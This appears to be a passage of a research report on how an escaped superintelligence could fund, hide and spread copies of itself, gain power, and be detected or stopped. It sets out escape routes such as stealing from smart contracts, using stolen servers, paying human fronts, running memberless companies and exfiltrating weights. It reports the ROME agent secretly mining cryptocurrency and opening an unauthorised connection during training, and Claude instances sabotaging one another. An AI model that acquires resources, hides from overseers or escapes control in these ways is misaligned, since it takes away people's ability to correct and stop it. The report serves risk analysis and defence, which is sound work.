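Suppose an older data-centre card rents for $1 to $2 an hour and a newer one for $2.50 to $4. A small model that fits on one older card costs $24 to $48 a day to run. A model with 5 trillion parameters, which needs at least 63 cards, costs about $3,800 to $6,000 a day on newer ones.

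The small copy could cover its rent with one $600 project every 12 to 25 days, but a model of that size can't yet do most such projects. The large copy would need six to ten projects a day. That should be easy for a superintelligence with enough customers, since it would probably finish each one quickly and could work on many at once. The AI manager of the shop in Project Vend set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter, or about $163 a day, which is far less than the large copy would need. Even if the stock cost nothing, that would pay for only a few older cards.

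New copies also compete with existing ones for paid work. Suppose customers spend a fixed $1 million a day on work that the copies can do, and the copies split that money equally. The number of copies can grow until each one's share only just covers the daily cost of running it.

| Copy | Cards | Cost per day | Copies that $1 million a day can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 older card | $24 to $48 | About 21,000 to 42,000 |
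| 5-trillion-parameter model | 63 newer cards | About $3,800 to $6,000 | About 165 to 265 |

A lack of money can therefore stop a population from growing well before the hardware runs out. But total spending is unlikely to stay fixed, because cheaper work attracts new customers. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that spending rose by about 65%, though some of that growth would probably have happened without the fall in price.

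SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, ratings and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one. Buyers seem to have started treating freelancers as more interchangeable, and copies of one AI model are about as interchangeable as workers can be. But prices may not fall everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

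An escaped copy may also have to compete with lawful sellers of the same model. If its developer sells access to a superintelligence, few customers would pay an anonymous copy more than the developer charges. If the weights are public, anyone with enough cards can offer the same service, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the cards. Falling prices therefore give an advantage to copies on stolen machines, which would keep nearly everything they earned, while copies that rent machines would earn enough to survive but have little left to grow.

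A superintelligence that controlled all its copies could avoid some of this by adding no more workers than its customers needed. It could also sell products it has to make only once, such as software or a drug design. None of these tests measures how much it could earn that way.

### Stealing it

An AI could get money without customers by stealing it. Researchers have measured AI's ability to steal mainly by testing it on smart contracts. These are programs that hold money on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) and release it according to fixed rules. If the rules contain a flaw, someone may be able to take the money, and usually no bank can reverse the payment.

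OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 117 flaws in smart contracts, mostly from public auditing competitions. In one part, agents try to drain funds from flawed contracts on an isolated blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on this part when the test launched in February 2026, which OpenAI has since revised to 71.0%. GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 33.3%.

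Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training, because most of the flaws were public before the models came out. They tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts to carry out a theft in simulation failed.

That was in March, and later results are higher. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeat 200 past thefts on simulated copies of the blockchains as they were at the time. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% and took $57.4 million in simulated money, at a cost of $2.39 per case. This test was easier in one respect, because the researchers told the agents the location and type of each flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 thefts that became public after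 the training data of every tested model ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. With eight attempts at each theft, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money.

They may still explain part of the older scores. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered known cases so that the original attacks no longer worked unchanged. When agents had access to the public answers, their success rate fell by an average of 10.9 percentage points.

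Most of these tests use contracts that someone has already robbed, but an AI looking for money would also have to search contracts that may have no flaw. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had GPT-5 search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, and the search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw. At that rate, an AI would need to find a new flaw every two to five days to rent one older card, and about 35 to 55 a day to run the 5-trillion-parameter model.

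The rewards vary widely around the average. In the same researchers' test on recent thefts, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from one of them, enough to run the large model for 1.5 to 2.5 years, so an AI that steals may need only one big success.

Real thefts would be harder in some ways. The agents in this test began with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, a fortune that a newly escaped AI would not have. Human thieves are also looking for the same flaws. GPT-5 found two, and a thief exploited one of them four days later. Defenders can also use AI to repair contracts. A superintelligence would have an advantage over thieves and defenders only while they lacked equally capable AI.

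A theft involves no signed agreement or identity check. The blockchain keeps a public record of each payment, but the record doesn't show who controls the wallet. The developers of a flawed smart contract can be just as hard to identify. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two flawed contracts, one didn't answer and the researchers found no way to contact the other.

### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

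Mining means doing calculations that help run a cryptocurrency in return for new coins. It turns computing power into money without needing a customer or stealing coins from anyone's wallet. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that an agent had done this during its training, and the researchers' own account, *Let It Flow* (2025), confirms the mining.

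A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts returned in several training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself. It had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The researchers had not asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require it to.

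This is good evidence that training can lead an agent to divert computing power without being told to, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted money. The researchers do not report how much the agent mined, whose wallet was to receive the coins or whether the agent could have spent them. They call the behaviour a side effect of training an agent to use tools. The agent might have been gathering resources for later or repeating something it had picked up from text about servers. "Freed itself" also goes further than the evidence, because nothing in the account suggests that the agent moved to another machine.

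The law on such cases is unclear. TechRound, citing Forbes, reports that laws against hijacking computers for mining hardly apply, because the computers belonged to Alibaba. The analytics firm TRM Labs holds that the people who design, deploy, authorise or benefit from an AI are responsible for it, which could mean several people here. In practice, Alibaba could answer for the processors, since it owned them and could stop the training. But if the agent alone had held the keys to the wallet, no one would have been answerable for the coins those processors mined.

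An AI with a wallet can also lose its money. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde misread a request for a small donation and gave a social media user its entire holding of one token, worth $441,000. An OpenAI employee, Nik Pash, created the bot, so it was clear whom to ask about the payment, but the payment still could not be reversed. A superintelligence would be unlikely to make this mistake, and irreversible payments would help it keep whatever it had moved out of other people's reach.

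### Renting and taking computers

An AI that rents a server needs an account and a way to pay. The hosting company then has a customer's name, but the name may be false or belong to somebody who knows nothing about the AI. Companies differ in how carefully they check customers' identities.

If an AI takes over a machine, the records identify the wrong person, its owner or renter. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents seized a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, and the contract and bill stayed in that customer's name. If a model were copied onto a stolen server, as Air and colleagues had their agents do, the records would still name the server's owner, who would also pay for the electricity.

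An AI would pay almost nothing to run stolen machines, so the break-even calculation hardly applies to them. But it could use them only until the owner noticed, and an owner who lost the use of 63 expensive cards would probably notice quickly.

A superintelligence inside a laboratory may not need to rent or steal computing power, since a developer that values its work will pay for more machines and be answerable for them.

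### People who act for an AI

An AI can also pay people to do things that require hands or a legal name. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend tried to do this when an employee reported shoplifting. It offered that employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

Someone who unknowingly works for an AI is in much the same position as anyone with an anonymous client. Others might knowingly help, for money, out of loyalty or because they think the AI's plans are good. Such a helper can open a bank account, sign a lease and appear in court. There would then be an identity check, a contract, a payment record and a person to sue, but the AI would be making the decisions.

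The law can already punish these helpers. As Arbel and colleagues explain, people who commit a wrong on someone else's behalf are normally still liable for it themselves. But a helper who is liable for $10 million of damage and has $5,000 in savings can pay only about $5,000, and jailing the helper takes little from the AI, which can look for another.

The arrangement is also risky for the AI, because the money in the helper's account legally belongs to the helper. If the helper spends it, the AI can't sue, and it can't complain to the police without revealing itself. A superintelligence would probably be good at choosing helpers and would not trust any of them with much at once, but it would still depend on people who could change their minds.

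### Companies with no human members

In most places an AI can't own property, because only people and recognised organisations can. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might one day become "electronic persons" with legal responsibilities, but no such law followed.

A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, so an AI that controlled one would have most of the benefits of ownership. But Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its members can agree to run it in almost any way they like.

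In the mid-2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the flexibility of LLC law could let a program control a company that has no human members. In his example, the founder and only member of an LLC signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, then resigns. If the company survives the resignation, the program directs it and its property.

Critics doubt that a company with no members would survive. One US model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, and a judge might refuse to read a business law as permitting such a company. Bayern has suggested ways around this, such as two companies that are each other's only members. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki thinks the danger justifies banning algorithms from running businesses. Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki expects companies run by algorithms to be useful mostly for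 crime, and worries that they would move to whichever jurisdiction had the weakest rules.

The gap probably matters less than the debate about it suggests, because an AI doesn't need a company with no members if it can find one whose only member ignores what it does. That member could be someone who signs the papers for a fee and never looks at the accounts. People have long hidden money behind such owners without AI.

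### Registered companies for AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company designed for AIs, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment without one would have no legal force. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, for example to spend up to a certain amount.

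This would link every official act to a human owner and give courts something to take from the AIs themselves. The AIs that run an A-corp need its money and computers for their own goals, so a fine would hurt them whether or not they cared about the law. Punishment would therefore work because of instrumental convergence, which people usually treat as a reason to fear AI. The AIs would also have a reason to keep control away from AIs with different goals, including any copies they didn't trust. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that were careless about who had control to lose their money and close.

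The punishment works only on AIs that need resources inside the system. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, and suggest requiring it for access to things that AIs can hardly do without, such as US markets and computing power. An AI that refused to register would have to rely on stolen machines, human helpers, private wallets and countries that did not take part. A superintelligence might do quite well with those, even if a weak AI might not last long. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl see no need for a new kind of company. They argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents, and that people and the firms that deploy AI should remain responsible.

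The human owners of an A-corp would not answer for everything it did. They could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but few people could reasonably have prevented something only a superintelligence could think of. Victims could still claim against the A-corp's own assets, which might be worth far more than a human helper's savings. But if the AI had already moved the money abroad, the company would have nothing left to pay them, and its owner would have a good defense against any claim.

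## How capability turns into power in the world

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist. An AI with plenty of money and computers may still lack it. To get what it wants, the AI may need a law changed, a factory built or an army to stand aside, and the people who could arrange this may refuse.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, the capacity to act in many different ways. Power over people doesn't always harm them. A good basketball coach has power over the players, who accept it because it makes them better. Bales describes three ways in which powerful AI systems could disempower people:

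- Domination: the systems control what people do, without any legitimate claim to.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to feed and house themselves or to build lives they find meaningful.
- Disenfranchisement: people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

One form of disempowerment can happen without the others. For example, people might live comfortably under AI systems that made every important decision. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting such powerful AI is speculative.

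Intelligence alone may not be enough to give an AI power. Many people think it would be, because humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and seem to owe this to being cleverer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and an uneducated human alone in a forest may do worse than a chimpanzee. Humans also had roughly their present brains for tens of thousands of years before they built a city. Much of their power comes from things they accumulated, such as tools, knowledge and ways of organising large groups. A superintelligence would start with most of the written knowledge, but it would still have to acquire the tools and organisations.

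### The case that power would follow easily

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described skills that would give an AI unusual power. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, summarises them. The AI could improve its own design, break into computers, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, develop weapons and plan better than any human. These skills can support one another. For example, an AI that lacks a laboratory can earn or steal the money to hire one.

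Bostrom thought such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail against all other actors combined. Few actors in history have come close. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A decisive lead would therefore have to be larger, or belong to an actor more willing to use it.

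Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a comparable number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks everyone would rightly be worried.

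The estimate of several hundred million copies depends on how much computing power each copy needs. If a useful worker needs ten times as much as assumed, the estimate falls to several tens of millions, which is still a very large workforce. A bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the copies all work together against people. Karnofsky assumes this deliberately, to separate what AIs could do from what they would want to do. But instances of one Claude model sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted, so we can't assume copies would cooperate.

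People could also unplug the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects them to find somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or convincingly pretend to work for the company that owns their servers. A protected site could then grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

Carlsmith used a six-premise argument to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. The fifth premise covers the step from seeking power to getting it. Assuming that AI systems had already sought power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage, he gave a 40% chance that the problem would go on to disempower nearly everyone permanently. So even though he takes the danger very seriously, he thought people would more likely than not contain it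 at this stage. But the 40% covers systems that outperform the best humans at only some important tasks, so the figure for a superintelligence should presumably be higher.

Carlsmith also points out that people could lose power without any single AI taking over. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person or government rules the world. People could likewise lose their influence if many competing AIs did most of the world's research and ran most of its economy.

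### The case that the world would get in the way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture confuses capability with power. In an interview quoted by the blog irvingwb (2025), Narayanan says that power is "not just a property of the AI system itself" but also depends on the system's surroundings. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, US air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known. A better control tower design wouldn't help much, because the problem isn't a lack of good designs.

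Physical experiments are another limit. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) contrasts mathematics, where ideas can be checked quickly, with medicine. An AI might design a promising drug in hours, but making it and testing it in mice and then in people still takes years. Carlsmith, on the other side of the debate, also notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and that some kinds of research need workers and laboratories that are hard to hide.

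In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad applies a similar argument to AI research itself and doubts that AI would improve itself at an explosive rate. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The slowest part of the research process also limits progress, so speeding up everything else may help very little.

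This report assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so the remaining doubts are about what it could do next. An AI that can copy itself can make up for a shortage of researchers by running more copies as soon as it has the chips. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, or at least identifies no bottleneck that is clearly strong enough to prevent it.

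New technology usually changes the economy slowly because companies have to build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. A hospital, for example, may need years to adopt an AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that attackers are an important exception to their argument about delay, because an attacker can skip these steps and needs only a working attack. Their argument about attacks depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, not on how fast businesses change.

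Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks people who dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible do so too quickly. Nielsen sees the basic problem as the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technology. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

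### A formula for the disagreement

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce output. Let I be the amount of thinking available and K everything else that action requires, such as machines, workers, energy, time for experiments and official permission. Y is what gets done. If I and K both start at 1, Y is also 1 in each formula below.

If thinking is a poor substitute for everything else, a suitable formula is

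Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/K).

With K fixed at 1, the term 0.5/I shrinks towards zero as thinking increases. Y then approaches 1/0.5, so even unlimited thinking only doubles output. If thinking is a good substitute, a suitable formula is

Y = (0.5√I + 0.5√K)².

Under this formula, Y has no ceiling. A hundredfold increase in thinking raises Y to (5 + 0.5)², or about 30. Y also has no ceiling under a formula between the two, Y = √(I × K), but it grows more slowly.

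| Thinking (I), with K = 1 | Output with poor substitution | Output in the middle case | Output with good substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the second column, and Bostrom's fits the last. In the second column, it hardly matters whether a system thinks ten times or ten thousand times better than people, so debates about how intelligent it could become would be mostly irrelevant.

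An AI's power also depends on what others can do. Suppose an AI has 100 units of thinking and controls 1% of the world's inputs other than thinking, while everyone else has one unit of thinking and the other 99%. If thinking is a poor substitute for those inputs, the AI gets about 2% as much done as everyone else combined. If it is a good substitute, the AI gets about 26 times as much done, which looks like a decisive strategic advantage. But if everyone else has an equally capable AI, they get slightly more done than the first AI even when thinking is a good substitute. An AI's lead may therefore matter more than its absolute ability, and a superintelligence would have a strong reason to act before anyone built a rival.

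Karnofsky doubts that rivals would help much if AIs with similar goals coordinated against people. In the formula, the thinking done by everyone else's AI would then count toward the side opposing people.

The formulas also don't determine how fast K could grow. With poor substitution and unlimited thinking, Y is twice K. If K grows by 3% a year, output rises by about a third in ten years. If K doubles every two months, output is 64 times as high after one year. Epoch AI describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and calculated that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it in weeks. The calculation assumes the robot labour, so it is better evidence about how an advanced robot economy could grow than about how an AI without robots could start one.

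Different tasks would also need different formulas. Proving a theorem requires very little besides thought, while testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks requires observing patients for years. Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AIs to need only a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI replies that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what equipment they have, and estimating how long they would take.

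Such estimates can be useful. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed from physics that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Until people make more of these estimates, nobody can say with much confidence which column of the table applies to the technologies that would matter most in a conflict.

### What an AI could buy, borrow or do without

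A superintelligence could try to change K by buying some inputs, persuading people to supply others, and looking for methods that need less of whatever is scarce.

| Input | How an AI might get it or avoid needing it | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent, buy or steal it, or write more efficient software | New chip factories take years to build |
| Human labour | Pay, promise, persuade or threaten | People can refuse, talk or change their minds |
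| Factories and robots | Order from manufacturers, or take over automated plants | Most plants still need people |
| Experimental results | Use existing data, simulations and better-designed tests | Some processes can't be hurried |
| Official authority | Advise the people who hold it, or act through a company | Courts, elections and rival officials |

Inventing a way around a bottleneck often moves the delay elsewhere. For example, an AI might find something in the blood that seems to predict heart attacks. A trial could then measure that instead of waiting for heart attacks, and finish in months instead of years. But a longer study would first have to confirm the link. Past patients' records might provide that evidence at once, if they happened to include the right measurement.

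An AI seeking power would also choose its tasks. It could concentrate on software, finance, theft or whatever else needed the fewest scarce inputs, and would have no need to modernise air traffic control or run a drug trial. We could therefore infer little about its progress in those areas from slow progress in most of the economy. It might eventually need something physical, such as a weapon or a power station, but by then it could already have a lot of money.

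### Theorems and productivity

Mathematics is close to a pure test of thinking, and AI has advanced in it very quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, found that in the previous six months mathematicians and AIs had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

The economy has not changed like this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. An earlier estimate, in slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference, put AI's contribution to labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

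The poor-substitution formula predicts this contrast, but we would also see it early on if thinking were a good substitute and businesses hadn't yet reorganised around it. Six months is very little time for a company to change how it works, and most companies have no use for a proof. The productivity figure also doesn't show what growth would have been without AI. It measures what people have done with AI inside existing businesses, whereas a system pursuing its own aims would not have to wait for a company's annual budget. The figure is therefore decent evidence that thinking doesn't immediately transform everything, but weak evidence about how much power a superintelligence could gain if it tried.

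### Predicting events and changing minds

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people with simple tools in forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or in persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would be very useful to an AI seeking power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skilled teams already forecast close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance. The economics blog Noahpinion makes the related point that even an AI with unlimited computing power can't extract more information from data than the data contain. The writer Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, and that better tools will improve human forecasters too.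 That is true, but forecasters who get their advantage from an AI also have to rely on it to tell them the truth.

A small edge in forecasting could be worth a lot of money. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% averages a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% averages 0.22, which is nearly the same. But if a market sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar when the event happens, the first forecaster can expect to make about 17% on each ticket. An AI that was only slightly better at forecasting than the best humans could therefore become rich, at least until others noticed and prices changed.

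*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found that the best models did worse than expert human forecasters, though they might have matched the average person on a forecasting site. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the result is a poor guide to current systems and a worse one to a superintelligence.

Evidence on persuasion is somewhat stronger, though it too comes from older models. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or the model. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent,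 it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate.

These experiments measured what people said they believed after a conversation they had agreed to have. Changing someone's opinion of a tax policy is much easier than getting them to hide a server from the police. The studies don't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because none tested whether people would act against their own interests.

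But an AI wouldn't need to persuade most people, and approaching many of them would risk exposing it. If it approached a million people, and one in 10,000 agreed to help while one in 1,000 of the others reported it, it would have 100 helpers and the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports. A superintelligence working in secret would do better to pick its targets carefully, or to offer a deal that really was in the helper's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover such deals.

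### Machines that can do physical work

An AI that controlled capable robots would depend much less on human helpers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers. Most of them do a few fixed jobs in a factory, and people maintain them. An AI that took over all of them could damage a lot of production, but it couldn't use them to run a mine or repair a power line.

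Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories would make an especially large difference, because an AI that controlled them could use them to make many other things, including more robots. Companies have a strong commercial reason to build such machines, and a superintelligence could help design them. So the shortage of robots protects people at first, but less each year if factories produce them in large numbers. Karnofsky adds that AIs could work with manufacturers to produce robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take control, and that the manufacturers might not know what they were building.

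### Small groups that gained great power

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. People who worry about AI sometimes cite such cases to show that a small newcomer can defeat a much larger society. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, argues from history that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself and locks in the result.

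The cases support this less well than they seem to. The Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, horses and ships, and smallpox killed enormous numbers of their opponents. Tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, fought alongside Cortés, and the Inca empire had just been through a civil war. The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

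The comparison between Cortés and a superintelligence holds up in part, because both could gain power through allies. Cortés brought little across the ocean, and most of his army were local people who had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. A superintelligence could find similar allies, since somebody nearly always gains from a rival's defeat. It would also be better than Cortés at languages and planning, and it wouldn't need supplies shipped from overseas. But its opponents would know how Cortés won, and many of them would have AI systems of their own.

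### Taking power and being given it

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways superhuman AI might come to control the future. The AI might destroy humanity quickly, using new technology or superior strategy, or it might gradually gather more power and resources than people have. In the gradual case, people may hand over much of the power themselves.

Seizing power is risky for an AI. It has to prepare without anyone noticing, overcome any remaining resistance and succeed before people can respond. A failed attempt would warn everyone. A useful AI can avoid these risks if people give it power voluntarily. A company might first ask it which suppliers to use, then let it place orders that a manager approves, and later let it place them alone because the manager had always approved them.

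The company may keep formal control throughout while its managers review a shrinking share of the AI's decisions. A manager who can review 50 decisions a day checks 5% of them when the AI makes 1,000, and 0.5% when it makes 10,000. A company that waits for human approval may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the reduced oversight have a reason to accept it.

This could happen to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work and provide the revenue, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, even if no AI rebels and every step is legal. In Bales's terms, people would be disenfranchised without anyone dominating them. Voters who still controlled the government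 could use the extra revenue to support themselves, so the outcome would depend on whether they kept that control as their labour became less valuable.

People have handed work over to AI more slowly than many expected, at least in careful professions. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in radiology yet employs more radiologists than before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of US doctors said in 2024 that they used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors have reason to be careful, because they can lose their licences or be sued by patients. But these figures involve AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and a doctor who ignored a superintelligence that was nearly always right might face legal trouble for doing so.

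The AI that people come to rely on may be misaligned. Karnofsky expects misaligned AIs to behave well most of the time and wait, as rebels often do, until they have a good chance of winning. By then they might already operate factories, vehicles and weapons that people had handed over to them. People would have supplied the K that the AIs lacked, and the AIs could then seize power against much weaker resistance.

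Even if an AI seizes nothing, a company that can't understand its AI's decisions can answer for them only by paying for any damage afterwards.

Authority given to an AI is easiest to take back early. An electricity company that lets an AI run its grid can take over again while it still employs engineers who know how to do the job. Ten years later, most of them may have retired, and the AI may have made the grid more efficient in ways that no human team could manage. The company would still have the right to switch the AI off, but doing so might cut off the city's power.

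## What could detect, trace or stop a replicating system

Few people would hesitate to switch off an unauthorised copy of an AI on a stolen server, though a city may hesitate to switch off an AI that runs its electricity grid. But someone would first have to find the copy and have the right to remove it.

Defences outside the developer's laboratory can stop an AI from making copies, keeping them running, paying for them or using them to gain power, but they don't change its motives. Whether they would work against a superintelligence depends on what they rely on. Greater intelligence doesn't make a large model fit on a machine with too little memory, but it does help an AI find flaws in a security system.

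### Guarding the weights

An AI that can't get its weights out of the laboratory can't make a full copy of itself elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) lists measures it planned in 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and only with a colleague's approval, while files of fake weights would help reveal intruders. A superintelligence might find a flaw in these controls or talk an employee into approving a request.

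A slow connection is harder for an AI to get around. If the only line out of the building carried 10 megabits per second, copying out a 5-terabyte file of model weights would take about 46 days. But a company that sells access to its model needs a much faster line. If its customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, the line must carry 4 terabytes of text daily, and at that speed the weights could leave in little more than a day. The physical limit therefore protects a model best when hardly anyone outside uses it, and it doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone can already download their weights.

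### Checking customers and tracing payments

In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, describes an AI that arranges to run on another company's hardware. Its developer can no longer unplug it, and whoever is paying for the hardware may not know the AI is there.

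Identity checks by computing providers would make it harder for an AI to pay for its copies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The checks rely on law and don't require outwitting anyone, but they establish only that a person opened the account. A human helper could pass them honestly, though investigators would then have someone to question.

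Unlike a small model, a large one would also attract attention because of its rental bill. The 63 accelerators for one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would cost about $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year to rent.

Payments leave traces too. In May 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoin, and the FBI followed the money through bitcoin's public ledger and recovered about 64 of them within a month. Investigators needed more than five years to recover most of the roughly 120,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. A superintelligence couldn't erase the ledger, though it might make its payments very hard to recognise. Tracing works best when the money reaches a business that obeys court orders, such as an exchange or a hosting company. Investigators have no payments to trace if an AI runs on stolen machines and spends nothing.

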